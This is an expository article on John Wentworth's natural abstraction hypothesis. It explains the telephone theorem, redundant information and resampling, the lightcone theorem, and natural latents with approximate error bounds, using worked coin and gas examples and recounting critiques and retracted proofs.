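# The natural abstraction hypothesis: do distant parts of a system depend on only a few shared variables?

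## What the hypothesis says and what its local version says

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture with three parts. The first is that the information about a physical system that is relevant to things far away can be summarized with many fewer variables than the system itself has. The second is that human concepts are summaries of this kind, and the third is that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, would arrive at roughly the same summaries. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), has developed the idea in online essays since 2020. Its usual statement comes from his *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

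A gas in a sealed box is the standard example. A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description would need the position and velocity of each one. But the volume, temperature and amount of gas summarize it well enough to calculate the pressure on the walls from the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, and knowing where the individual molecules are would hardly improve the answer. Similarly, a gear consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is all we need to know about it to predict the rest of the gearbox. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth counted six parameters for the position of a water bottle that contains about a mole of particles, and a few more for the lid.

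### What counts as far away

Any summary drops information, so there has to be some rule about which questions it must still answer. In *Public Static* (2020), Wentworth pointed out that the rule is useless if the questions can be chosen to fit the summary. A street map answers every question about the city whose answer is on the map, and if only those questions count, then anything is a good summary of anything. He therefore fixed the questions in advance by requiring a summary of a system to preserve whatever information is relevant to variables far away from that system.

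Two variables are far apart, in his sense, when all the influence between them passes through many other variables. If those variables are noisy, the fine detail is lost. The physical distance can be small. On a computer chip, a wire's exact voltage is irrelevant a few microns away, except for the 0 or 1 it encodes. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat every other star as a point, because at that range only the star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass matter. For the gas, the distance can be in time, since the box's state now and its state an hour later are separated by its states at all the moments in between.

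The information that survives over a distance may depend on the direction one looks in. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that the summary of the house would differ between the two beams, but he was less willing to agree that it depends on what the observer wants. Soto (2024) suggested in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* that pressure is useful only to creatures who care about large-scale patterns. Wentworth replied that it would still be natural for someone who cared about the later position of one particular molecule. To a very good approximation, pressure, temperature and volume contain all the information in the gas's earlier state that is useful for predicting that position.

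### The parts of the hypothesis

In 2021, Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary of much lower dimension than the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. He regarded the first two as empirical and convergence as closer to a mathematical claim that one would hope to prove for particular kinds of learner. To test abstractability, he proposed running a detailed low-level simulation of a realistic system and checking whether the information relevant at a distance is low-dimensional.

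Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of the programme, divided the hypothesis differently. Their universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and their redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions are well described mathematically as functions of redundant or conserved information. Information is redundant if it can be read off many different parts of the system. A gear's rotation speed is redundant because it can be calculated from any small patch of the gear, using the average velocity of the patch's atoms and their distance from the axis. The velocity of a single atom is not redundant. The reviewers thought people sometimes conflated the two hypotheses, which differ because universality concerns minds, while redundancy is a property of the world whether or not anyone observes it.

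The subject here is abstractability, which belongs mostly on the redundancy side of that division. It could hold even if the other sub-claims failed, since there might be small summaries of the world that some minds ignore or that people have no words for. A correct summary determines which information matters, but not which concepts to use. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a gear's temperature and rotation speed. Both are redundant, and so is any weighted sum of the two, but nobody would call the weighted sum a natural concept.

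Wentworth cared about the hypothesis because of AI alignment. People value trees, cars and other people, which are abstractions that nobody knows how to define in terms of the underlying physics. If the whole hypothesis were true, those concepts would have precise definitions, AI systems would tend to form them unprompted, and researchers could hope to find them inside a trained network.

### The vocabulary

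To illustrate the mathematical terms with the gas, let A be its state now, B its state an hour from now, and S the list of its energy, number of molecules and volume.

Two variables are independent if learning one does nothing to improve a guess about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if the same is true for someone who already knows the third. A and B are certainly not independent, because a hot gas in an insulated box will still be hot in an hour. But someone who already knows S gains next to nothing about B from further detail about A. When this holds exactly, S mediates between A and B:

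P(A, B | S) = P(A | S) P(B | S)

Because S is computed from A here, the equation is equivalent to P(B | A) = P(B | S), which means that the summary S predicts the far-away part B as well as all of A does.

The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. The gas now and the gas in an hour have positive mutual information. If S mediates perfectly, it accounts for all of this information, so the mutual information that remains once S is known, I(A; B | S), is zero.

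A Bayes net is a diagram of random variables with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. For the gas, each small region at each moment could be a variable, with arrows into it from the same region and its neighbours a moment earlier. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of the net from the rest, so that the two are independent given the set. A complete snapshot of the gas half an hour from now is a Markov blanket between A and B. It therefore mediates between them, but it is useless as a summary because it is as large as the gas. Markov blankets like this are easy to find, and the hypothesis adds that a much smaller summary also mediates between A and B.

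A latent variable is a quantity that we don't observe directly but that explains what we do observe. For example, no single molecule has a temperature, but temperature explains why thermometers at opposite ends of a box of gas agree. Much of the later theory concerns what Wentworth calls natural latents, which are latent variables that mediate between parts of a system and can also be recovered from separate parts of it.

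In the gas example, an exact A and B cannot be independent given S, because in classical mechanics the exact positions and velocities now would determine the state an hour later. The independence holds only if A is recorded to a finite number of digits, as an instrument might record it. This restriction weakens the claim less than it seems to, since every observer has limited instruments.

### Why most detail should be lost

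Chan, Lang and Jenner set out the three parts of the proposed explanation: local interactions, noise and chaos. Physical interactions are local because nothing travels faster than light, so one thing can affect another at a distance only through a chain of neighbours. Each link is noisy because untracked influences disturb it, so a little information is lost at each one. Over a long chain, almost all the information is lost except what is passed on nearly perfectly. Chaos, the tendency of small differences to grow, speeds up the loss, so a moderately long chain is enough.

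The gas molecules behave like billiard balls. A post titled *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* describes their motion in terms of the digits of their positions. With each round of collisions, the large-scale behaviour depends on digits further to the right. A measurement gives only the first several digits, so after a while it no longer helps predict where any molecule will be. Total energy is an exception because collisions transfer energy between molecules without changing the total, so an initial error in measuring it stays the same size.

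A calculation in the same post shows how little missing information can make a quantity almost impossible to predict. It uses a function that assigns each string of a million bits a one-bit output chosen by a coin flip. Someone who knows the entire table of outputs and all but 50 of the input bits still faces 2⁵⁰ possible inputs. Very nearly half of those inputs give a 1, so that person knows only about 10⁻¹⁵ of a bit about the output. Almost all functions with many inputs behave this way. Quantities that can be predicted from partial knowledge are rare, and the conserved quantities of a gas are among them.

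Wentworth turned the argument about chains into his telephone theorem, according to which only perfectly conserved information survives in the limit of long distance. This explains why detail is lost, but not how much is left. A system could still conserve a great many things at once, as a hard disk in a drawer keeps trillions of bits for years. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that most information "presumably" is not perfectly conserved. That is the empirical part of abstractability, and only measurement can establish it.

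### The local version

To find the summary of A directly, one would have to work out the probability distribution for B implied by each possible value of A, then group together the values of A that imply the same distribution. In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), Wentworth noted that this problem is #P-hard for a general Bayes net. That means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle, which computer scientists believe is harder than finding one solution. He added that particular cases might well be manageable, but he took the result as a reason to use approximations from the outset.

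He approximated every variable as a weighted sum of its parents in the net plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. This reduces finding the summary to routine matrix arithmetic. One computes the matrix of covariances between the variables in A and those in B, then applies a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the matrix into independent directions, each with a number for its strength. The number of summary variables equals the number of directions with strength above zero.

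Few real systems are linear, but smooth ones are approximately linear over small changes, and the local version of the hypothesis relies on this. It is "local" in the sense used in calculus, meaning that it concerns small changes around one state of the system. The word has an unrelated meaning in "local interactions", which run only between neighbours in space, as in the mechanism above. The local version could be true or false of a system whatever the range of its interactions.

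Wentworth later tried the idea informally on a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. For such a network, the Jacobian at a given input is the table of derivatives showing how much each pixel changes when each input number changes slightly. The procedure that trains the network already computes such derivatives. One pass of it gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input, and takes not much more computation than running the network. The local version of the hypothesis is that patches of the picture that do not touch each other respond strongly to the same few directions of change in the input, and otherwise respond to different directions.

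A made-up case with three inputs may help. Suppose that near one particular picture, small changes d₁, d₂ and d₃ to the inputs alter the brightness of a patch of sky by 5d₁ + 3d₂ and that of a distant patch of grass by 4d₁ + 2d₃. If the changes are independent random nudges, each with variance σ², the two patches have a covariance of 20σ², and all of it comes from d₁, which might be something like the time of day. Someone who knows d₁ learns nothing more about the grass by looking at the sky. In general, write J_A and J_B for the rows of the Jacobian that belong to the two patches, and V for a matrix whose columns are the shared directions, at right angles to each other and of length one. The condition is that

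J_A (I − VVᵀ) J_Bᵀ ≈ 0

or in words, that with the shared directions removed, the responses of the two patches are uncorrelated. For Gaussian nudges uncorrelated means independent, so this is the mediation equation again on a small scale, with the amounts of movement along the shared directions in the role of S.

The local version is a weaker and vaguer claim than abstractability. It sets no thresholds for "strongly" and "few". Two patches can never share more directions than the network has inputs, so a low count is meaningful only when it is well below that number. A derivative also describes only the neighbourhood of one state, so the shared directions may differ from one picture to the next. They will not include a difference that no small change can produce, such as the difference between a picture of a dog and a picture of a lorry.

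The local version is also in some tension with the mechanism. Wentworth says the linear approximation works when noise is small and the system is not chaotic, which in practice mostly means that the system has friction. A gas is chaotic, so within even a small fraction of a second the derivatives of its later state with respect to its earlier one grow enormous and the approximation breaks down. A test with derivatives can therefore show that a smooth system has small summaries, but not that chaos made them small.

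## Theorems about information that survives over distance

Wentworth proved his telephone theorem in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). He named it after the children's game in which people whisper a message down a line. The words usually arrive garbled, though the last person might still guess roughly how long the message was. The theorem describes what information can still arrive when the line is very long.

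### The proof

A region of a system can be surrounded by a Markov blanket, then by a second blanket that doesn't overlap the first, and so on outward. If the region is a toaster, the blankets could be successive layers of air between it and a thermometer across the kitchen. For a box of gas, they could be snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. If the region is M₀ and the blankets are M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, any influence of M₀ on M₃ has to pass through M₁ and M₂. The variables therefore form a Markov chain, in which each one depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor.

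The first step is to show that information about M₀ can only fall along the chain. Consider how much two neighbouring blankets together reveal about M₀. We can add up their contributions in either order, and the totals must agree:

I(M₀; Mₙ) + I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The second term on the left is zero, because Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ. Rearranging gives

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0

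The information lost in one step is exactly what the nearer blanket could add for someone who already knows the farther one. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

Mutual information also can't go below zero. Since it never rises, it must approach a limit if it starts out finite, so the loss per step must shrink towards zero. The limit may be zero, in which case no information about the start survives.

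The last step is to ask what a blanket must be like if it loses nothing at all. In that case the right-hand side of the second equation is zero, and it follows that

P(M₀ | Mₙ = a) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁ = b)

for every pair of values a and b that can occur together. In other words, observers at the two blankets would draw the same conclusions about the start. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for that whole conclusion, meaning the probability distribution over M₀ that someone would hold after seeing Mₙ. Then fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint: a quantity that one can compute from either side and that always comes out the same. It carries everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀, since someone who already has the right conclusion gains nothing by going back over the evidence.

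For the gas, the constraints are that energy, the number of molecules and volume are conserved. If somebody discovered another constraint on how the molecules move, Wentworth would add it to the list of state variables. The raw reading may change from layer to layer. For example, the air across the kitchen is cooler than the toaster. No information is lost if the difference is predictable, because one can correct for it, but unpredictable draughts do destroy information.

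In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Leon Lang proved the last step in both directions for variables with finitely many values. He showed that a step along the chain preserves all the information if and only if a deterministic constraint carries it. Most real chains keep losing a little information at every step, so one also needs a version for the limit. Chan, Lang and Jenner proved one for variables that are discrete or have a probability density. They showed that fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to a limiting random variable, so the conclusions at successive blankets become arbitrarily close.

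### Bits in a chain

Suppose M₀ consists of two fair coin flips, written as bits. At each step the chain copies the first bit exactly and flips the second with probability 0.1. After n steps the second bit differs from its original value with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2. The information it still carries about that value is one bit minus the entropy, in bits, of whether the two differ.

| Steps | Chance that the second bit is wrong | Information in the second bit | Information in the first bit |
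|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.32 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.079 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.008 bits | 1 bit |
| 20 | 0.494 | 0.0001 bits | 1 bit |

Someone who reads both bits after ten steps is certain of the first bit's original value but only 55% confident that the second still has its original value. After eleven steps, they are still certain about the first, but their confidence about the second falls to 54%. In the limit, that confidence is 50% whatever value the second bit has, and the summary contains only the first bit.

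If every step of the chain copies 1,000 bits exactly, no information is lost, so the limit is 1,000 bits and the deterministic constraint is the entire string. The theorem still applies, but the summary is as large as the system.

A reader commenting on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics close to tautological. In their view, the theorem amounts to the claims that the best summary for predicting M₀ is the probability distribution over M₀ and that one can't go on losing information forever. The reader thought Wentworth really wanted to replace those distributions with quantities such as pressure or volume, and saw no way to find such quantities in a general system.

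The same reader noticed that the theorem fixes one target, M₀, and moves the observer away from it. Abstractability instead requires a summary of one nearby object that can be used to predict many distant things. Along a single chain this difference doesn't matter, because a summary of M₀ that suffices for predicting Mₙ also suffices for predicting everything beyond Mₙ. But many chains lead away from any object, and each might require a different summary.

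### Constraints that never quite hold

A chain can also carry information indefinitely without any exact constraint, which Wentworth called the big loophole. In his example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then cuts two pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, so no piece has exactly its parent's length.

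But generation n has 2ⁿ pieces, and their errors mostly cancel in the average. The average therefore moves by only about σ/√(2ⁿ) at generation n, which is about 3% of σ by the tenth generation. The variances of these movements add up to σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which never exceeds σ². After any number of generations, the average length is still as good an estimate of the original string's length as a single measurement with error σ.

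The constraint here, that successive averages are equal, holds only in the limit. At any particular generation, the probability of exact equality is zero. Some information is lost early on, and the rest survives through constraints that are only approximate at each step. Wentworth has sometimes summarized the theorem as saying that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, which is a little misleading. He suspected that every constraint that holds only in the limit involves averaging over independent errors, but he had no proof.

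### Redundancy and resampling

The summary in the telephone theorem depends on which blankets one draws. In the house with two antennas, blankets stacked along one beam would preserve the television programme, and those along the other would preserve the heart rates. Wentworth wanted a single summary that worked for any sequence of blankets, and in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) he proposed finding it by repeated resampling.

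Redundant information is the information about a system's initial state that survives repeated resampling of its variables. Each step picks one variable at random and replaces its value with a new one drawn from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. If X⁰ is the initial state and X^∞ is the state after a very large number of steps, the redundant information is their mutual information, I(X⁰; X^∞). The resampling procedure is called Gibbs sampling, and statisticians normally want its results to stop depending on the starting point as quickly as possible.

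Suppose a slip of paper records the result of a coin flip. We can alternately erase each value and restore it from the other forever without losing the bit. But if the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of disagreeing with the value it came from. This is the noisy bit from the table above, and after ten redraws the latest value carries about 0.008 bits of information about the first.

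The same reasoning links resampling to the telephone theorem. If information passes through a long series of non-overlapping blankets, then in the limit it must be possible to compute it from each blanket separately. When we redraw a variable in one blanket, the other blankets still fix the value of the shared quantity, and the new draw has to agree with it. Resampling therefore preserves the information. In a gear, for instance, erasing one patch of metal does not erase the rotation speed. This argument holds for any choice of blankets, so the full set of information that survives resampling should include the telephone summary for every choice. This combined summary may be larger than any of the separate ones, and it still depends on how we divide the system into variables.

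This argument is informal, and Chan, Lang and Jenner said they could not be sure it would hold once formalised. One difficulty is what "a very long time" means. In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, resampling eventually erases all information about the starting values. Wentworth illustrated this with a stick and many noisy measurements of its length. Suppose there are 10,000 measurements, each with an error of 1 mm. Redrawing the stick's length from the measurements moves it by about 0.01 mm, and redrawing the measurements moves their average by about the same amount. After 100 rounds the average has drifted by roughly 0.14 mm, so it is nearly conserved. After a million rounds it has drifted by about 14 mm, and the information about the original length is lost.

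Information can survive forever only if there are infinitely many variables, and then the result depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Wentworth wrote that he would ignore these subtleties and hope that a mathematician would resolve them. A commenter pointed out that, with infinitely many variables, the surviving information might often be infinite too, and so could not serve as a small summary. The definition also counts information as redundant when it is in only two places, like the coin flip. Picking out information that is present in many places would require erasing several variables at a time.

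Wentworth also made the stronger claim that distant parts of the system become independent once one knows everything that survives resampling. His proof uses a preliminary theorem, which states that if each variable in the original system interacts directly only with its neighbours, this remains true after one learns the outcome of the resampling. Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of the preliminary theorem was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. The stronger claim therefore currently has no valid proof, though the argument in the gear example doesn't rely on it.

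### The hoped-for exponential form

Even a small summary could be hard to compute with. Describing how the wood in one part of a chair depends on the wood in another would in principle require a probability for every combination of states of the small patches of wood. With 100 patches and ten possible states each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Wentworth hoped to use a result from statistics to show that the probability distributions have a much simpler form.

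The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem dates from the 1930s and deals with repeated independent measurements. A statistic is sufficient if it contains everything that the data reveal about the unknown parameters. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares are sufficient, whether there are ten measurements or ten million. For the Cauchy distribution, which has a similar hump but heavier tails, nothing shorter than the full list of values will do. The theorem is that, under certain regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists only for distributions of the form

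P(x | θ) = h(x) exp(u(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here g(x) is a short list of features of the data, u(θ) gives each feature a weight, h(x) doesn't involve the parameters, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Distributions of this form make up the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution and the distribution physicists use for a gas at a fixed temperature, where the only feature is energy. One can store such a distribution as a few features and weights instead of the enormous table.

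Wentworth's generalised version allows the measurements to depend on each other, as long as each one interacts directly with only a few neighbours. If a low-dimensional statistic is sufficient for the parameters, the distribution has the exponential form except for a limited number of variables. The exceptions are few when the statistic has far fewer dimensions than there are variables and each variable has few neighbours. Lang wrote out the proof for *Natural Abstractions*, but some regularity conditions still need to be clarified.

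This theorem assumes that a low-dimensional summary exists and derives the shape of the distribution from that, so it can't prove that there is such a summary. Wentworth acknowledged this when a reader asked. He was looking elsewhere for conditions that would limit the summary's dimension.

To apply the theorem to abstractions, he planned to treat the final state of the resampling process as the parameters and the information that survives resampling as the sufficient statistic. That would work if the surviving information were low-dimensional and if the variables kept their neighbour-to-neighbour structure once the final state was known. The second condition is the locality theorem, so the faulty proof of that theorem undermined this plan too. In 2022 he had mentioned a proof of the exponential form, but he then told Chan, Lang and Jenner privately that the proof was wrong, that he had no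 other evidence for the claim as stated, and that he thought there was an 80% chance the claim was false. The estimate was informal, but he had strong reason to hope the claim was true. In May 2023 he wrote publicly that he no longer thought the form he had wanted a year earlier would work.

### Is the summary small?

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth wrote that the abstractability claim was "now basically proven", provided that the proofs roughly held up and the loopholes weren't critical. He then acknowledged that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary.

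Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the whole content of the claim is that the summary is low-dimensional. They agreed that the universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but they based this belief on intuition and examples, and warned readers not to treat the theorems as significant evidence for it. They added that no purely mathematical argument could settle the matter, because it is easy to write down mathematical structures in which the redundant information is not low-dimensional. The chain that copies 1,000 bits is an example of such a structure.

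Wentworth basically agreed, replying that he had been overexcited when he wrote the passage and had claimed too much. For a while, intuitions from physics had led him to assume that deterministic constraints imply low dimension in practice, but in hindsight he thought this arguably wasn't true in general. The assumption holds for an isolated gas, which has only a few conserved quantities, but not for the hard disk in the drawer.

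Extra assumptions may still limit the dimension. Wentworth once suggested that if a system conserves a lot of information in one direction, it should have less capacity to carry information in perpendicular directions, so most pairs of distant regions would share little information. This is only a suggestion so far, but it could become a useful theorem about our kind of physics.

### Infinite and finite distances

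The other objection is that the theorems are about infinite distance, while people use abstractions at finite distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner again use the example of the gear, whose rotation speed is supposed to be a model case of a natural abstraction. The rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise has washed it out. An abstraction that kept only what survives in the limit would therefore leave out the rotation speed.

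The two regimes can give very different results, as a change to the two-bit example shows. If the chance of a flip is one in a million per step, the bit still carries 0.99 bits of information after 1,000 steps, 0.013 after a million, and zero in the limit. The theorem correctly classes this bit as lost, but it is almost perfectly preserved over the first thousand steps.

The telephone argument also limits losses on finite chains. The total loss can't exceed the information present at the start, so a chain that starts with 1,000 bits can have at most 100,000 steps that lose 0.01 bits or more. On a much longer chain, most steps must lose less than that. But the argument doesn't determine which steps those are or how much information remains when the chain reaches them. The reviewers thought that finite distances raise other questions, such as whether a system's levels of abstraction are clearly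 separate or blend gradually into each other.

Wentworth accepted this objection too and said that finite approximations had been a major focus of his for the past couple of months. He partly defended his informal proofs by saying that he had not yet known the right way to handle approximation and saw little point in polishing statements that would have to change. One reviewer replied that most of the work would probably be in getting from the existing ideas to real results about finite systems. Wentworth conceded that this had already been harder than he expected.

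In May 2023 Wentworth published a result for finite systems called the lightcone theorem. It uses resampling again, but for a fixed number of steps, T. The starting state X⁰ has the same probability distribution as the system, and each step redraws some variables, no two of them adjacent, given their neighbours' values. Given X⁰, any groups of variables in the final state that are at least 2T links apart are independent. The independence is exact even though T is finite, which surprised Wentworth. A year earlier he would have guessed that something like it held approximately for large T.

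This holds because a random draw can affect only neighbouring variables at the next step, so its influence spreads by at most one link per step. After T steps, two groups 2T links apart have no random draws in common, so only the starting state, X⁰, could make them correlated. For example, in a row of 1,000 thermometers resampled for ten steps, groups of readings at least 20 places apart are independent given the starting state.

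The starting state X⁰ consists of 1,000 readings, so it is as large as the system it is supposed to summarise. In the comments, a reader complained that the theorem only lets one discard information that could never have mattered. Wentworth replied that the resampling steps also erase a lot of information in X⁰ that could have mattered, and that he wanted to remove that too. One can do this by replacing X⁰ with the probability distribution it implies for the final state. More steps erase more detail, but the independence then holds only at greater distances. He did not show that what remains is small. He listed two open problems: finding summaries that are minimal when one tolerates some error, and representing them efficiently.

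## Approximate versions and what they guarantee

The lightcone theorem left open how to find a small summary when some error is acceptable. Since 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have worked on this through natural latents, which are mediating variables that can also be recovered from each part of a system. In their 2023 post *Natural Latents*, they introduced the mathematics and described the handling of approximation as a major piece missing from earlier work. Their 2025 paper, also called *Natural Latents*, gave a simpler and stricter version.

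### Why exact natural latents are rare

Call the two parts X₁ and X₂ and the latent variable Λ. In the exact case, Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and the redundancy condition means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

This is a deterministic constraint like those in the telephone theorem. Together, the two conditions divide the system's possible states into separate blocks, labeled by Λ. Each value of X₁ occurs in only one block, as does each value of X₂, and within a block X₁ and X₂ are independent.

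Even a little noise removes this block structure if it gives every combination of values a nonzero probability. Then there is only one block, and its label carries no information. That label can mediate between X₁ and X₂ only if they are already independent. Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent for two separated regions of a gas, but it is only approximate because estimates of it from the two regions differ slightly.

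A forum post, *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), connects this to older information theory. Gács and Körner studied the largest variable that one can compute exactly from either part. Wyner studied the smallest variable that mediates exactly between the parts. An exact natural latent has to be both, and most distributions have no such variable. Two correlated Gaussian variables, for example, have no exact natural latent unless each determines the other.

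### The conditions with error terms

The approximate version gives each condition an allowance in bits:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red

The first line limits how much the two parts still reveal about each other once Λ is known. In the second, H(Λ | X₁) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once X₁ is known. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) uses low conditional entropy as its definition of "approximately determined" and leaves open whether this implies that some function of X₁ usually equals Λ. It does when Λ has finitely many values, because the best guess of Λ from X₁ is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits.

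This is the deterministic form of redundancy. The 2023 post used a looser, stochastic form, in which either part has to provide nearly all the information about Λ that both parts together provide:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

The difference matters when Λ contains noise. Suppose Λ is the temperature of a gas, rounded to the nearest degree, together with the roll of an unrelated die. Neither region of the gas contains any information about the roll, so once the first region is known, the second adds nothing about Λ, and the stochastic condition still holds. The deterministic condition fails by log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Two people could therefore have stochastic natural latents for the same gas that include rolls of different dice, and neither could work out the other's latent in full. Any latent that satisfies the deterministic condition also satisfies the stochastic one.

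### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, each equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it in two batches of 100, X₁ and X₂. Λ is the coin's bias, which starts with one bit of uncertainty. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is exactly zero.

Redundancy depends on how well one batch identifies the bias. The best guess is 0.7 if heads outnumber tails and 0.3 if tails outnumber heads. When the bias is 0.3, a batch of 100 flips has 30 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6, so 50 heads is more than four standard deviations above the average. The binomial probability that heads outnumber tails is 9 in a million, and the probability of an exact tie is 13 in a million. Someone who breaks ties at random would guess wrong about once in 64,000 batches.

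Most batches leave far less doubt than that. After 30 heads and 70 tails, the odds in favour of 0.3 are (7/3)⁴⁰ to 1, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1. Averaged over all possible batches, the remaining uncertainty H(Λ | X₁) is about 0.00006 bits. The bias is therefore very nearly an exact natural latent. Smaller batches do much worse:

| Flips per batch | Chance that the majority misleads | Chance of a tie | Uncertainty about the bias after one batch |
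|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.88 bits |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.10 | 0.32 bits |
| 100 | 0.000009 | 0.000013 | 0.00006 bits |

Single flips still become independent once the bias is known, but one flip gives little information about the coin's bias. For the same reason, two flips of a coin whose bias could be anything have no good natural latent, an example given in the 2023 post.

The total number of heads in both batches fails as a mediator, even though it is a more precise summary of the data. Someone who knows the total and has seen the first batch can subtract to get the exact number of heads in the second, so the total creates a new dependence between the batches. *Natural Latents* (2023) gives a version of this example with a die and says that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this kind of excess precision.

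### What a mediator has to determine

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two latent variables, Λ and Λ′. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ satisfies the redundancy condition, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to recover it, then Λ determines Λ′.

The idea is that X₁ and X₂ both contain Λ′, and everything the two parts have in common has to pass through Λ. So Λ must contain Λ′ as well. To include errors, start by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ:

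H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone nearly determines Λ′. For the other term, adding X₂ to Λ′ can only increase the information about X₁, so

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red

The second step uses the fact that X₂ alone also nearly determines Λ′, which leaves X₁ little to add. Putting the pieces together gives the bound that the paper uses:

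H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The paper's worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, records the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so by the theorem the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

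Carol's median is easy to recover from either batch, but it is not a natural latent, because it explains only a small part of the information the batches share. By the usual large-sample approximation, they share about 3.9 bits. The median contains at most one bit, so nearly three bits remain unexplained.

If a latent satisfies both conditions, the theorem implies that any other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. The theorem also implies that it determines every other variable recoverable from both parts, so it is the largest such variable. Two natural latents for the same parts must therefore determine each other, so they are the same variable under different labels.

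Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables. They assume each agent's latent mediates between the two parts. If Alice's is also a natural latent, she can be sure it is a function of Bob's, whatever his is. In the two-valued coin example, Bob might track which of two factories made the coin, or he might memorise the first batch of flips. If his latent mediates exactly, it determines the bias to within 2 × 0.00006, or about 0.00013 bits.

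They also proved the converse. X₁ is a mediator between X₁ and X₂, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Bob could therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. For Alice's guarantee to cover both choices, her latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee holds only if a natural latent exists, and Wentworth and Lorell say explicitly that one often does not. Like the telephone theorem, the theorem does not show that the latent is small, so abstractability is still an empirical question.

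### Limits on how small the errors can be

The conditions are harder to meet when the coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1 than when it has only two possible values. No finite batch determines all the digits of the bias, so the deterministic condition requires rounding it first. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a 2026 post, shows that the stochastic condition also has a problem, because a second batch as long as the first adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the first batch is. The second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate, and halving the variance of a bell curve always reduces its entropy by half a bit.

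An error of half a bit is a small share of the total when the batches are long. A million flips provide about nine bits of information about a bias that could be anywhere between 0 and 1. But the absolute error doesn't shrink with more data, so a theorem that requires errors near zero doesn't apply to this latent.

The same post uses a result by Sula and Gastpar to derive the smallest possible errors for a pair of Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. If the latent must mediate exactly, the redundancy error for at least one of the two variables is no less than ½ log₂(1 + ρ). This minimum approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, but drops to zero when the variables are identical, because either one can then serve as the latent.

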